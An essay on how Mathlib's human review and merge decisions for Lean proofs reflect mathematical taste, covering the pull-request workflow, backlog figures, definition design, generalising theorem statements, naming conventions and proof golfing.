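# Review and merge decisions in formal mathematics libraries as a record of mathematical taste

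## How a proof becomes part of Mathlib

Mathlib is a library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, and a program checks every step of the proofs. The library dates from 2017, and mathematicians have since used it to formalise recent research, including Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao's proof of Marton's conjecture in additive combinatorics. In *Growing mathlib*, a talk on 14 October 2025, Rothgang (2025) put its size at 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions (software generates many of them), in about 2 million lines of code by 650 contributors.

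Lean can check that a proof is correct, but people decide whether it enters Mathlib. They read the code, ask for changes and sometimes reject it. They do nearly all of this in public, usually after the code has passed every automatic check. Years of these reviews therefore form a record of which correct mathematics mathematicians prefer, though how much anyone can learn from it depends on the review procedure.

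### What Lean checks

Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide*, a manual for people who comment on proposed changes, illustrates tidy formatting with a small theorem about brackets. Under another name and with other letters, it reads:

```lean
theorem mul_four_regroup {M : Type*} [Semigroup M] (p q r s : M) :
    p * q * r * s = p * (q * (r * s)) := by
  rw [mul_assoc, mul_assoc]
```

After the name, `mul_four_regroup`, comes the statement, which runs as far as the sign `:=`. It concerns any semigroup `M`, meaning any collection with a multiplication that satisfies $(xy)z = x(yz)$, and any four elements of it. Lean reads a product without brackets from the left, so the claim is

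$$((pq)r)s = p(q(rs)).$$

The proof is the last line. `rw` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof, and it rewrites the goal with a known equation, here the semigroup law `mul_assoc`. The first rewrite turns the left side into $(pq)(rs)$ and the second turns that into $p(q(rs))$, so the two sides agree. The theorem's meaning depends on the definition of `Semigroup`, which is in another file.

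Nobody has to trust the tactics, because they produce a complete formal proof that the kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks step by step against the statement. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean allows with a warning. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Growing Mathlib* that a proof that compiles without `sorry` is correct and complete, as long as its author has not added axioms or tampered with Lean's internal record of what it has already accepted. The library's automatic tests check for added axioms and for this kind of tampering.

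This guarantee covers only the step from the definitions to the theorem. Lean can confirm that a definition is valid, but not that it matches what its author meant, and Mathlib's statement of values describes checking definitions as perhaps the most important function of human review. For example, the small Schröder numbers, a sequence in combinatorics, begin 1, 1, 3, 11, 45. According to a proposed correction in Mathlib's review queue on 14 March 2026, the library's definition produced 1, 1, 1, 3 instead, and the extra 1 made it hard to write the sequence's generating function correctly. If the contributor was right, all of the library's theorems about the small Schröder numbers were correctly proved but described a different sequence.

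Subtraction is a more common source of error. Lean rounds negative results up to zero when subtracting natural numbers, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a statement that uses subtraction can be provable without meaning what its author intended. Baanen and colleagues mention a prototype program that flags such subtractions when no positivity assumption is available.

The lemmas around a definition give some protection against mistakes in it. Mathlib's contributors call these lemmas the definition's API, a term borrowed from programming. Later work uses the definition through them, without unfolding it. The API for the absolute value would include $|-x| = |x|$ and $|x+y| \le |x|+|y|$. Reviewers ask for an API with each new definition partly for convenience, and partly because a definition is more likely to be the intended one if the expected facts follow from it.

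### One pull request, step by step

A pull request is a proposed change to the library. Its public page on the code-hosting site GitHub holds the discussion and the successive versions. Pull request 28685 was in Mathlib's review queue on 13 May 2026. Its author, mitchell-horner on GitHub, proposed 323 lines proving one form of the Erdős–Stone theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if every vertex in a large graph has edges to slightly more than a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of all the vertices, then the graph contains $r+1$ groups of $t$ vertices each, with an edge between any two vertices from different groups.

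The first advice in Mathlib's contribution guide is to discuss the work on Zulip, the community's chat site, before and while doing it. The contributor then makes a personal copy of the library (a fork), writes the new code on a separate branch, and opens a pull request. According to the guide, contributors should also submit small, self-contained pieces, which can mean dividing a theorem among many pull requests. The Erdős–Stone proposal, for example, depended on seven earlier pull requests and was the first of several leading to the full theorem. While one pull request waits for another, a bot keeps it off the reviewers' queue.

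Opening a pull request triggers continuous integration, a set of automatic tests that compile the library with the change and run linters, which are programs that flag violations of style or design rules. Baanen and colleagues counted 36 linters that inspect each command in the code (26 from Mathlib, 10 from packages it relies on) and 17 that inspect the finished library. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis had already described nearly all of those 17 in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020).

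Many of the problems linters catch are in layout, such as overlong lines or missing file headers, but a few linters check the mathematics. One warns about hypotheses that a proof never uses, which can mean that the theorem holds more generally than its author thought. Another flags a tactic whose output may change as the library grows when a later tactic needs the goal in an exact form. The kernel accepts such a proof today, but the proof may fail after the next update.

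Code that compiles and passes these checks is build-passing. It is merge-ready only when maintainers would accept it into the library, and the purpose of review is to get it to that point.

A pull request appears on the review queue only if it passes the tests, doesn't conflict with newer changes, isn't waiting for another pull request, and has no label marking it as unfinished or awaiting its author. Mathlib's status pages show contributors which conditions they still have to meet. Other programs label each pull request by subject, suggest reviewers with the right expertise and spare capacity, and post a summary of renamed lemmas and changed imports at the top of the pull request's page.

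People then read the submission and ask questions. These range from formatting, which a beginner can judge, to whether the new material fits the library's design, which takes several months of familiarity to judge, by the estimate in Mathlib's review guide. Some requests don't involve the theorem or its proof. In pull request 5580, for example, the author had added a theorem listing five equivalent conditions for a family of linear maps to be equicontinuous. A reader of the code asked for an explanation in words and a pointer to the related theorem about normed spaces, and the author wrote a paragraph describing all five conditions and the special case.

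After comments like these, someone usually adds the label "awaiting-author", which takes the pull request out of the queue. The author revises the code, marks each comment as resolved and removes the label, and the pull request returns to the queue for another review. Ideally, each revision adds a commit, which is a saved version of the code. A snapshot is the state of a pull request at one commit. Mathlib's guide strongly discourages authors from rewriting the sequence of commits once review has begun, because that would hide which changes answered which comments.

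Anyone studying the decisions also benefits from an intact sequence of commits. The merge combines all the commits into one, so the library's own history shows only the final version. If a comment led a contributor to generalize a theorem, that comment and the narrower version survive only on the pull request's page.

When a member of the reviewer team thinks the code is ready, they write "maintainer merge" in a comment, which adds a label and notifies the maintainers. By 13 May, the Erdős–Stone pull request had reached this stage, collected 19 comments and spent 69 days in review. Only a maintainer can then move it forward, by approving it or delegating it. Delegation lets the author issue the merge command themselves after making a few last corrections or taking a final look. A maintainer can also be the first person to read a pull request and can approve it without a reviewer's recommendation.

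A bot called bors does the merging. It rebuilds the library with the approved change added to the newest version, and merges the change only if every test passes. This last build catches conflicts between changes that work separately, before they break the shared library.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

Baanen and colleagues liken reviewers to a journal's referees and maintainers to its editors. The comparison is a good one, except that most journals keep their referee reports private. Anyone may comment on a Mathlib pull request, and the review guide encourages it, but only the reviewer team can make a recommendation with official weight, and only a maintainer can give approval. Mathlib's page on the reviewer team describes its members as experienced people who have shown quality in their contributions and reviews. A history of helpful reviews is a key criterion for joining either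 team. The community also holds regular meetings where reviewers and interested contributors go through code together, partly to train new reviewers.

Most contributors probably learned their craft by having their own code reviewed, and reviewers come from among them. Standards can persist this way even where nobody has written them down. The record of review and merge decisions therefore reflects the preferences of a fairly small group that trains its own successors.

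In January 2025, Rothgang (2025) listed 49 reviewers and 28 maintainers in *Scaling mathlib*. In October, Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, of whom 26 were maintainers. Between these two counts, Baanen and colleagues wrote that there were around 30 maintainers and that the number was growing steadily, but Rothgang's counts show no such growth in 2025. Reviewers still do a good part of the work. According to the January slides, 1,659 of the 4,986 merged pull requests numbered above 15,000, or one in three, had a reviewer's recommendation before they were merged.

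The backlog is easy to misread, because the number of open pull requests is several times the number that anyone could review today. In August 2024 the total hovered around 1,000, and on Zulip the maintainer Kim Morrison called it, with a smiley, "an embarrassing disaster". Another participant, Yaël Dillies, thought it less embarrassing given that the queue itself stayed at around 200. In the same thread, which records the exchange under Tan (2024), in *Number of open PRs*, Michael Rothgang sorted the thousand:

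| State in August 2024 | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Ready for review | about 200 |
| Waiting for changes by the author | about 230 |
| Work in progress | about 230 |
| Blocked by another pull request | about 150 |
| Held up only by a merge conflict | 65 |
| Other, including experiments and tests | the rest |

A year later Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests. The closest-dated figure for those awaiting review comes from the Mathlib Initiative, a Renaissance Philanthropy programme that pays for professional help with the library. Its *Roadmap* for October 2025 to September 2026 gives a backlog of about 300 and a median wait of around two weeks. Together, the figures suggest that about one in five open pull requests was waiting for a reviewer in both years, while the number waiting grew by half.

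The Mathlib Initiative set a goal of answering 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026, and promised quarterly reports on response times. Each round runs from when an author submits or revises a pull request to the next response, so a pull request that needs five rounds can meet the target each time and still take months. The Erdős–Stone proposal's 69 days don't show how long a typical pull request takes, because the queue page lists the entries that have gone longest without an update first, and this one was near the top. According to a June 2026 copy of Mathlib's guide, contributors should expect a review within a few weeks, or sooner for small changes.

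In July 2022, Commelin (2022), in *PSA*, had already announced a "queue crisis" on behalf of the maintainers, saying that neglected pull requests were causing stress and holding up other work. That September, Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, announced changes to the review process, starting with topic labels, which were already in use. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from the library's pull requests, starts from the premise that review has become the bottleneck on growth.

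### Why maintainers are selective

Unlike a journal editor, who is finished with a paper after accepting it, Mathlib's maintainers undertake to look after accepted code indefinitely. Their slogan, in Mathlib's statement of values, is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point". If a new version of Lean or a change elsewhere in the library breaks a proof, the maintainers must see that someone repairs it.

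The promise takes a lot of work to keep. Lean has a new release every month, and contributors constantly rename, generalise and reorganise existing material. The most work came with the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is for practical purposes a different language. Baanen and colleagues report that the community ported on the order of a million lines in ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, they left a note wherever a faithful translation failed, and by the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 such notes. Roughly 1,500 remained two years later, after three people had spent part of early 2025 clearing them.

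Some reasons for refusing a correct proof have little to do with its merits. The review guide says there is no point in maintaining mathematics that nobody will ever use, and it recommends a link to the published literature partly as evidence that someone will. As more outside projects build on Mathlib, it also becomes more important to debate definitions before the merge, because a definition that turns out too narrow is hard to change once other people's work depends on it.

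Review also teaches. The comments may be worth far more to a newcomer than the contribution is to the library, which is one reason many reviewers are unwilling to spend time on submissions whose author is not human. A long exchange over a short lemma can mean that the lemma needed a lot of work, or that a reviewer had the patience to explain things to a beginner.

### Taste and engineering

Mathematical taste can be defined fairly exactly here as a preference among alternatives that the kernel has already verified as formally correct. People show this preference by what they accept, change or refuse.

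A choice between formally correct definitions is better set aside when it is a question of fidelity rather than taste. Both versions of the small Schröder numbers compile, so both are formally correct, but whoever chooses between them is comparing code with a sequence that already has a standard meaning. Taste comes in when several definitions capture the same concept and someone has to pick one.

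Engineering is harder to separate from taste, since the same people weigh both in the same review. Mathlib used to have a single structure for ordered commutative monoids, which are sets with a commutative operation, an order, and a rule that relates the two. Yuyang Zhao split it up, so users now ask for the operation, the order and the compatibility rule separately. The mathematics is the same, and the new form is wordier, which counted against it because contributors had generally preferred the combined style for its brevity. But Baanen and colleagues report that the change cut the time Lean spent searching for such structures by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. Someone who knew only that the maintainers had merged the change might think they preferred the separated form for mathematical reasons.

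Other preferences have both mathematical and engineering reasons. If a theorem remains true without a compactness assumption, dropping the assumption makes the theorem apply more widely, and users whose spaces are compact no longer have to prove that they are. It also lowers the chance that someone will have to restate the theorem later and break the projects that rely on it. A mathematician who cared only about generality and a software engineer who cared only about avoiding breakage would approve the same pull request.

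Could one reduce the whole business to engineering and simply measure it? A blogger, thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, remarks that there is no universal definition of a high-quality proof, lists shortness, robustness, good division into parts and quick compilation as the qualities people usually mention, and sketches a cost that a library could try to push down:

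$$\log T + \log V + \log \sum_p t_p^2 + \log C.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens of Lean code, $V$ the number of linter violations, $t_p$ the length of proof $p$ in tokens, and $C$ the number of processor cycles needed to compile everything. The squares penalise long proofs and so reward splitting them into lemmas. Taken literally, the formula gives a library with no violations a cost of minus infinity, but it is only a sketch. A machine can compute every term, but none depends on whether a definition is the useful one or whether anybody will want the theorem. The blogger expects that a library optimised for this cost would be strange in unforeseen ways.

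A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that computation is instant and broken proofs are repaired automatically. There would then be little reason to split up the ordered monoids or keep the linter for fragile tactics, but people would presumably still want the theorem without the compactness assumption.

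## What reviewers require of definitions and theorem statements

Reviewers first ask whether the subject of a contribution belongs in the library. According to Mathlib's statement of values, this is usually easy to answer, and the library's scope is limited because somebody must maintain whatever goes in. It is harder to tell whether a result that does belong is general enough for later uses. Nobody knows all of those uses, so Mathlib's review guide suggests asking instead whether the literature contains a more general version that needs only concepts the library already has. If it does, perhaps the contributor should prove that version.

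### Definitions and the lemmas around them

Reviewers pay the most attention to new definitions. The stated reason is that the library's users should be able to trust that a definition means what a mathematician would expect.

Reading the definition is often not enough to establish this. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give the example of the liquid tensor experiment, a project they led to verify a theorem of Clausen and Scholze in Lean. The formal statement takes two or three lines and looks much like the one on paper. It says that certain groups, written $\mathrm{Ext}^i$, are zero for every $i > 0$. But it rests on several thousand definitions, each built from others. If contributors had defined Ext to be always zero, whether maliciously or by mistake, the theorem would have been trivial and the kernel would have accepted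 it.

They addressed this by proving short facts that must hold for the intended objects. For example, if $C_n$ is the group of remainders on division by $n$, then $\mathrm{Ext}^1(C_n, C_n)$ must be isomorphic to $C_n$. This would be false for $n = 2$ if Ext were always zero. Commelin and Topaz compare this to concluding that a bird is probably a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one. The lemmas are few enough for a reader to check, unlike the several thousand definitions. They don't formally prove that the definitions match what was intended, since no formal system can express what somebody meant. But sometimes they leave no doubt that a definition is right. The project's tests include a proof that Lean's real numbers form a complete ordered field, and any two such fields are isomorphic.

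A definition's API serves the same purpose, and according to Mathlib it should ideally characterise the definition completely. The API also helps when someone rebuilds the definition. Partway through the liquid tensor experiment, contributors had Ext working for single objects but found that they needed it for complexes, which are sequences of objects linked by maps. Proofs that use only the properties listed in the API should need no edits after such a change, while those that depend on the construction of Ext may break, and Lean reports each one that does.

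Reviewers also want definitions to be general. A calculus textbook can define the derivative only for real and complex numbers, because its readers need nothing else. Mathlib's definition also covers the $p$-adic numbers, a family of number systems in which two integers are close if a high power of the prime $p$ divides their difference. Mathlib's manifolds can have infinite dimension, and its algebraic geometry allows coefficients from any commutative ring. The maintainers prefer general definitions because they want to support users in as many situations as they reasonably can, and because changing a definition later is troublesome.

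Reviewers have to choose between definitions when several are general and correct, a task the review guide marks as very difficult. The guide gives one rule of thumb, illustrated by lists of a fixed length $n$. Many introductions to type theory construct these lists as a new type for each $n$. Mathlib defines the same objects as ordinary lists with a proof that the length is $n$, so a user can set the proof aside and use everything the library has for lists.

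### A lemma restated

For theorem statements, reviewers check that the hypotheses are as weak as reasonably possible and the conclusion strong. The following example is invented, not taken from a review thread. Suppose a contributor wants to show that two continuous functions on the real line are equal if they agree at every rational number, and submits this:

```lean
theorem eq_of_eq_on_dense {f g : ℝ → ℝ} {s : Set ℝ} (hs : Dense s)
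    (hf : Continuous f) (hg : Continuous g) (h : ∀ x ∈ s, f x = g x) :
    f = g := by
  have hclosed : IsClosed {x | f x = g x} := isClosed_eq hf hg
  have hsub : closure s ⊆ {x | f x = g x} := closure_minimal h hclosed
  exact funext fun x => hsub (hs x)
```

The set `s` corresponds to the rationals and is dense, meaning that every real number is a limit of points in `s`. The first line of the proof shows that the points where `f` and `g` agree form a closed set, one that contains all its limit points. The second line uses this to show that the set contains the closure of `s`, which is `s` together with its limit points. Because `s` is dense, its closure is the whole line, so the functions agree everywhere.

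A reviewer would ask where the proof uses the real numbers. It never adds, compares or measures anything. The first line does need any two distinct values to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which is the Hausdorff condition, `T2Space` in Lean. So the contributor can restate the theorem and keep the three lines of proof exactly as they are:

```lean
theorem eq_of_eq_on_dense {X Y : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X]
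    [TopologicalSpace Y] [T2Space Y] {f g : X → Y} {s : Set X}
    (hs : Dense s) (hf : Continuous f) (hg : Continuous g)
    (h : ∀ x ∈ s, f x = g x) : f = g
```

The first version applies only to functions from the reals to the reals. Someone working with the $p$-adic integers, in which the numbers 0, 1, 2, … are dense, may want to know that a continuous function there is determined by its values at those numbers. With the first version they would have to copy the proof and change the types, but the second gives the result immediately. The second is also just as easy to use for real functions, because the conditions in square brackets are type classes, which Lean looks up automatically. Its library already includes a proof that the real line is a Hausdorff space.

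The Hausdorff condition has to stay. If `Y` has two points and its only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, then every function into `Y` is continuous, and two of them can agree on the rationals and differ at $\sqrt{2}$.

The conclusion could be stronger, though. The line beginning `have hsub` shows that `f` and `g` agree on the closure of any set where they agree, dense or not. But this is an inline claim, an intermediate fact inside a longer proof, so other proofs can't cite it. A paper might refer to such a fact with "by the proof of Lemma 3". Commelin and Topaz explain that this is impossible in Lean, because once Lean has checked a proof, it keeps only the fact that the proof is valid. Others can use the stronger fact only if the contributor states it separately.

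The maintainers think weakening a hypothesis is often worth the effort because a contributor does it once, while users may apply the theorem many times. They sometimes aim for stronger conclusions too, even when this takes substantially more work. For example, if a proof that a point with some property exists can be extended to show that the set of such points has positive measure, they want the theorem to state the stronger result.

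### How many statements are still too narrow?

Unnecessary hypotheses still get through review. Best (2022), in *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses*, discusses a lemma stating that $(ab)^{-1} = a^{-1}b^{-1}$ in any ordered commutative group, although the order plays no role. That is easy to spot, but it is harder to see what is unnecessary in the theorem that if there is a structure-preserving map from a field $K$ to a field $L$, then $K$ has characteristic $p$ exactly when $L$ does. (The characteristic is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or zero if no number of them does.) The proof still works if multiplication in $K$ depends on the order of the factors, and if $L$ is any semiring with more than one element, even one without subtraction or division.

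Best wrote a program that finds such cases by tracing which type classes a finished proof uses. One run over a library of about 80,000 declarations suggested 2,877 generalisations. This count is only a rough measure of what reviewers had missed, because some suggestions were wrong or useless, and a single run can't find theorems that become generalisable only after someone generalises another.

Not every lemma that now looks too specific was an oversight. In March 2021, contributors added rings without a multiplicative identity, and rings whose multiplication isn't associative, to a library that already had several thousand lemmas about ordinary rings. Some of those lemmas also hold for the new structures, but the reviewers who had approved them as general enough could have been right at the time.

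Best's program never became part of Mathlib. In a chat thread (Lean community, 2024), Best called it fairly successful but said that its false positives had kept it out. A year later, Vlad Tsyrklevich reported in another thread (Lean community, 2025) that a rough new version was already finding many possible generalisations. Many looked nice to have, but others probably wouldn't help much, such as weakening a hypothesis of one lemma deep inside a theory that otherwise concerns only the narrower case.

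Searching for weaker hypotheses is becoming routine. *AutoGeneralization*, a package in Lean's public index Reservoir, proposes weaker type classes for a theorem and has the kernel check the result. *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, by Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, presents an algorithm that also generalises over the particular constants in a proof, including constants related to each other. A program can find the weakest hypotheses that a given proof supports, but Tsyrklevich's example suggests that reviewers will still have to decide whether anybody wants the more general theorem.

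### Classical reasoning

Mathlib's contributors freely use the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, even if nobody can tell which. They also make almost no effort to give definitions that a computer could evaluate. In their statement of values, they explain that most current research isn't constructive, many results are false constructively, and constructive proofs are often longer and harder. They present this approach as pragmatic and don't claim it is a better way to do mathematics. It may also have helped recruit people, since *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) lists the focus on classical mathematics among the things that attracted the first users.

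The policy also affects theorem statements. A theorem about finite sets might assume that some procedure decides whether two elements are equal. Often only the proof needs this hypothesis. In that case, an optional linter, described in Mathlib's *Linters for Unused Instances in Types*, suggests deleting it and using classical logic in the proof. People who use the theorem then don't have to supply the procedure. Whether the new theorem assumes less depends on one's view of logic. A constructivist would say that it replaces a modest assumption with the law of excluded middle.

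### Three versions of the fraction field

The fraction field of a ring is the smallest field that contains it. The rational numbers $\mathbb{Q}$, for example, are the fraction field of the integers $\mathbb{Z}$. Mathlib's contributors formalised fraction fields three times, and theorems about some versions are easier to reuse than theorems about others.

Contributors first defined fraction fields by the textbook construction. Given a ring $R$ in which the product of two nonzero elements is never zero, the construction takes all pairs $(a, b)$ with $b \neq 0$ and treats $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ as the same fraction when $ad = bc$. Lean's rational numbers are built differently, so $\mathbb{Q}$ was isomorphic to the fraction field of $\mathbb{Z}$ but was not the same object. Mathematicians usually ignore such differences on paper, but in Lean contributors had to carry every theorem about fraction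 fields across the isomorphism before they could use it for $\mathbb{Q}$. The complex numbers with rational real and imaginary parts had the same problem. They are a fraction field of the Gaussian integers $\mathbb{Z}[i]$, but not the one that the construction produces.

The second version replaced the construction with a property. A field $K$ counted as a fraction field of $R$ if it came with an injective map $f : R \to K$ such that every element of $K$ has the form $f(a)/f(b)$. Contributors stated their theorems for any such map, so the theorems applied to $\mathbb{Q}$. But users then had to give Lean $f$ explicitly whenever they wanted to treat $K$ as an algebra over $R$, that is, to multiply elements of $K$ by elements of $R$. The workaround was a relabelled copy of $K$ that carried $f$, so people were again moving theorems between $\mathbb{Q}$ and a copy of $\mathbb{Q}$.

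The third version separates the map from the property. In the Lean 3 syntax of the time, a theorem about fraction fields begins like this:

```lean
{K : Type*} [field K] [algebra R K] [is_fraction_ring R K]
```

Here `algebra R K` supplies the map, which $\mathbb{Q}$ already had, and `is_fraction_ring R K` states that this map makes $K$ a fraction field. Lean can find both automatically. A theorem proved for every such $K$ applies directly to $\mathbb{Q}$, to the textbook construction and to the subfield of the complex numbers. It also applies to fields that later projects introduce. For example, the same line appears in *Formalizing the Ring of Adèles of a Global Field* (2022), which constructs an object from modern number theory for a whole class of rings and then builds on it for number fields. All three versions are correct, and a reader interested only in the mathematics might not notice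 the difference.

The definition of a Dedekind domain, a type of ring important in number theory, changed in a similar way. An older copy of Mathlib's documentation requires that a Dedekind domain not be a field, as many books do. Contributors later dropped the condition, and the newer documentation explains that they found it more practical to add it only to the theorems that need it. Users then sometimes have to exclude fields themselves. The adèles project restricts itself to Dedekind domains that aren't fields, and a comment in its code warns that one of its constructions doesn't give the expected set when the ring is a field.

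### Generality and its readers

Macbeth, a Mathlib maintainer, makes the case for generality with an example from the library's own history. Macbeth (2024), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, takes one step from the proof of the Lax–Milgram theorem, a standard tool for partial differential equations. The step concerns a bounded linear map $A$ on a Hilbert space (a complete space with lengths and angles) that satisfies

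$$\beta \|u\| \le \|A(u)\| \quad \text{for some } \beta > 0 \text{ and all } u.$$

One has to show that $A$ is injective and has closed range. The usual argument is a paragraph about convergent sequences and hardly uses the Hilbert space. It uses the inequality only to show that $A$ sends points at distance $d$ to points at least $\beta d$ apart.

The same argument appears in the proof of the contraction mapping theorem, a result about maps that shrink distances. Yury Kudryashov noticed this while formalising that theorem in 2020, and Macbeth links the observation to a comment on pull request 1859. Kudryashov named maps with this property antilipschitz and wrote a short theory of them. When Daniel Roca González contributed the Lax–Milgram theorem two years later, the argument took one sentence instead of a paragraph: $A$ is uniformly continuous and antilipschitz, so it is injective and has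 closed range.

Macbeth compares writing a formal library to writing an encyclopaedia. An article may need an argument only once, but an encyclopaedia will probably also cover the other places that need it. Habitually abstracting to avoid duplication assumes that mathematics contains such common ideas to find, and Macbeth admits that one has to be something of a Platonist to believe this.

Contributors do some of the work needed to meet reviewers' requirements. They often prove background results only in the form their own project needs, and Best notes that this leads to time-consuming revision before the library can accept the results.

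Generality also creates difficulties for readers, and these are harder to offset. Newcomers to Mathlib regularly ask whether it is missing vector spaces and group homomorphisms. It has both, but as special cases of `Module`, whose scalars can come from any ring (or even a semiring), and `MonoidHom`, a map between structures that need not have inverses. Generality prevents duplication in the library, but according to the review guide, it also makes existing results harder to find, and contributors often submit results the library already has in a more general form.

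Macbeth distinguishes a practical and a psychological obstacle to reading abstract statements. The practical obstacle is that, on paper, readers cannot be sure that an unfamiliar abstraction applies to the case at hand. This obstacle nearly disappears in a formal library, because the reader can look up the whole theory and Lean has checked that its conditions hold. The psychological obstacle remains, because abstract statements are still harder to take in. In the dense-set example, someone who knows only real functions can easily use the general theorem if they find and recognise it.

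Mathlib's maintainers want the library to be accessible to people whose only experience of code is LaTeX, but not at the expense of their other values, and they acknowledge that "much work remains to be done". In practice, generality takes precedence, and explanation comes from comments on each definition and from separate tutorials, courses and phrasebooks. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis observed in 2020 that large formal libraries in general can be difficult or impossible for outsiders to understand well enough to contribute.

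*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) proposes the more radical alternative of writing definitions and theorems in a formal language while allowing traditional proofs, with no commitment to using a proof assistant. This would remove much of the labour of formal proof. It wouldn't settle how general the statements should be, since someone writing for students and someone writing for specialists could still want different versions of the same theorem.

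### Shared taste and the library's needs

Mathematicians were generalising theorems to fit their proofs long before proof assistants existed. Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, gives the example of Fermat's little theorem, which states that $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime $p$ that doesn't divide $a$. Euler's proof, published in 1761, starts with the remainders of the powers of $a$. If any nonzero remainder is missing from this set, multiplying the set by it gives a second set of the same size that doesn't overlap the first. Repeating this divides the $p - 1$ nonzero remainders into sets of equal size. Euler used the arithmetic of remainders, but the modern version uses only the group axioms, so it proves Lagrange's theorem, that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group.

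Mathematicians have long disagreed about how far to generalise. Macbeth contrasts Bourbaki, the group of French mathematicians who wanted every argument in its proper general context, with Paul Halmos, who advised writers that when a proof shows slightly more than the theorem, that observation "can frequently be left to the reader". *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes the formal proof community as Bourbaki's heirs. Mathlib's reviewers clearly side with Bourbaki, and they have an additional reason to, because readers of a formal library can't use an observation that nobody has written down.

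Some of the reviewers' demands make sense only in a formal library. Best's program often suggested replacing "integral domain" with a list of weaker conditions whose only effect was to allow the ring with a single element. Best calls such changes mathematically insignificant, but recommends them because they save every later user from proving that their ring has more than one element. Similarly, the third version of the fraction field solved a problem that arises only when software treats isomorphic fields as different. Someone studying mathematical taste should give little weight to either example.

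The demand for an API seems closer to ordinary mathematical practice. It rarely matters in a textbook whether the real numbers are constructed from sequences or from cuts in the rationals, as long as the usual properties hold. But which details to hide depends on the reader. Avigad points out that the definition of a limit hides how fast a sequence converges, which simplifies calculus but removes the information a numerical analyst needs.

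The preference for general theorems also suits some subjects better than others. Commelin and Topaz describe connectivity reduction, a technique in combinatorics for proving facts about graphs and similar objects by first reducing to the connected case. The objects, the meaning of "connected" and the method of joining the pieces all vary between proofs, and Commelin and Topaz doubt that any single theorem could reasonably cover them. A reviewer therefore cannot ask a contributor to state the technique as a general lemma, even though combinatorialists may value it as highly as topologists value a good lemma of that kind.

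## What reviewers require of names, proofs and file placement

Even after reviewers accept a theorem's statement, they may ask its author to rename it, shorten its proof, document it or move it to another file. Most of these requests are easier to make than requests about generality.

### Working out a lemma's name

Suppose someone in the middle of a proof needs the fact that if $a < b$ and $c \le d$, then $a + c < b + d$. The library has it, but *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) counts 237,115 hand-written theorems in one version of Mathlib, so nobody knows them all by name. Mathlib's naming conventions let the user work the name out:

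1. Read the conclusion, $a + c < b + d$, from left to right and skip the variables. The conventions include a dictionary of symbols in which + is `add` and < is `lt`, so this gives `add_lt_add`.
2. Add the hypotheses in the order they appear, each after the word `of`. The first is `lt`, and the second, which has ≤, is `le`.

The result is `add_lt_add_of_lt_of_le`, the lemma's actual name. Someone who remembers only the first half can type `add_lt_add` and choose from their editor's completions. The same procedure gives `add_lt_add_of_le_of_lt` when the first inequality is the weak one.

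Other names take some learning. By this procedure, the lemma that the product of two positive numbers is positive would be called `zero_lt_mul_of_zero_lt_of_zero_lt`. But contributors write `pos` for "greater than zero" and often leave out the hypotheses, so the lemma is called `mul_pos`. Contributors admit that the conventions have gaps. Names don't record brackets or show that a variable appears twice, so $a + b - b = a$ could be either `add_sub_self` or `add_sub_cancel`.

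Mathlib's review guide gives an example of a name that needs correcting, in which an imaginary contributor has used `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1` for the lemma that if $a$ has an inverse, then $a^{-1}a = 1$. The lemma's name in the library is `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. The dictionary's word for multiplication is `mul`, and the name is clear enough without "equals 1". The prefix `IsUnit.` lets anyone with a proof `h` that $a$ has an inverse write `h.inv_val_mul`. The `val` stands for a conversion between types that mathematicians don't write on paper, and few people would guess to include it unless they knew how the library represents invertible elements. According to the guide, a lemma may have several suitable names.

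### Shortening and splitting proofs

Contributors call shortening a proof "golfing". Mathlib's statement of values includes "proof golfing, but not overgolfing", and explains that a lower line count is sometimes a side effect of a better proof but isn't the goal. A better proof can also be longer.

A suggestion on pull request 6140 shows what reviewers hope to gain. Let $b$ be a number between −1 and 0. Mathlib's logarithm satisfies $\log(-x) = \log x$ even for negative numbers, so $\log b$ is negative, and the author had to show that $e^{x \log b}$ tends to 0 as $x$ goes to infinity. With the local names changed, the submitted steps were:

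```lean
have e : log b = log (- -b) := by simp
rw [e, log_neg_eq_log]
have hpos : 0 < -b := by linarith
have hlog : log (-b) < 0 := by rw [log_neg_iff hpos]; linarith
refine tendsto_exp_atBot.comp ?_
rw [tendsto_const_mul_atBot_of_neg hlog]
show atTop ≤ atTop
rfl
```

The suggested replacement, here with a comment and a name for the remaining goal, was:

```lean
refine tendsto_exp_atBot.comp <| (tendsto_const_mul_atBot_of_neg ?hneg).mpr tendsto_id
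-- what remains is `hneg`, the claim that `log b < 0`
rw [←log_neg_eq_log, log_neg_iff (by linarith)]
linarith
```

The new first line contains the whole argument, which is that $e^y$ tends to 0 as $y$ goes to minus infinity, and that a negative constant times $x$ goes to minus infinity as $x$ grows. The last two lines prove the one remaining fact, marked `?hneg`, that $\log b$ is negative. In the original, this argument came after four lines of preparation.

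The smaller edits also help. The author had rewritten $b$ as $-(-b)$ to apply $\log(-x) = \log x$, but the suggestion applies the same equation from right to left and needs no extra fact. It also proves $0 < -b$ at the one place that uses it, so the reader doesn't have to remember `hpos`. The last two lines of the original relied on how Lean defines convergence. The suggestion cites the library's lemma `tendsto_id` instead, which should still work if someone changes the definition. A beginner may still find the original easier to follow, because it takes one small step per line.

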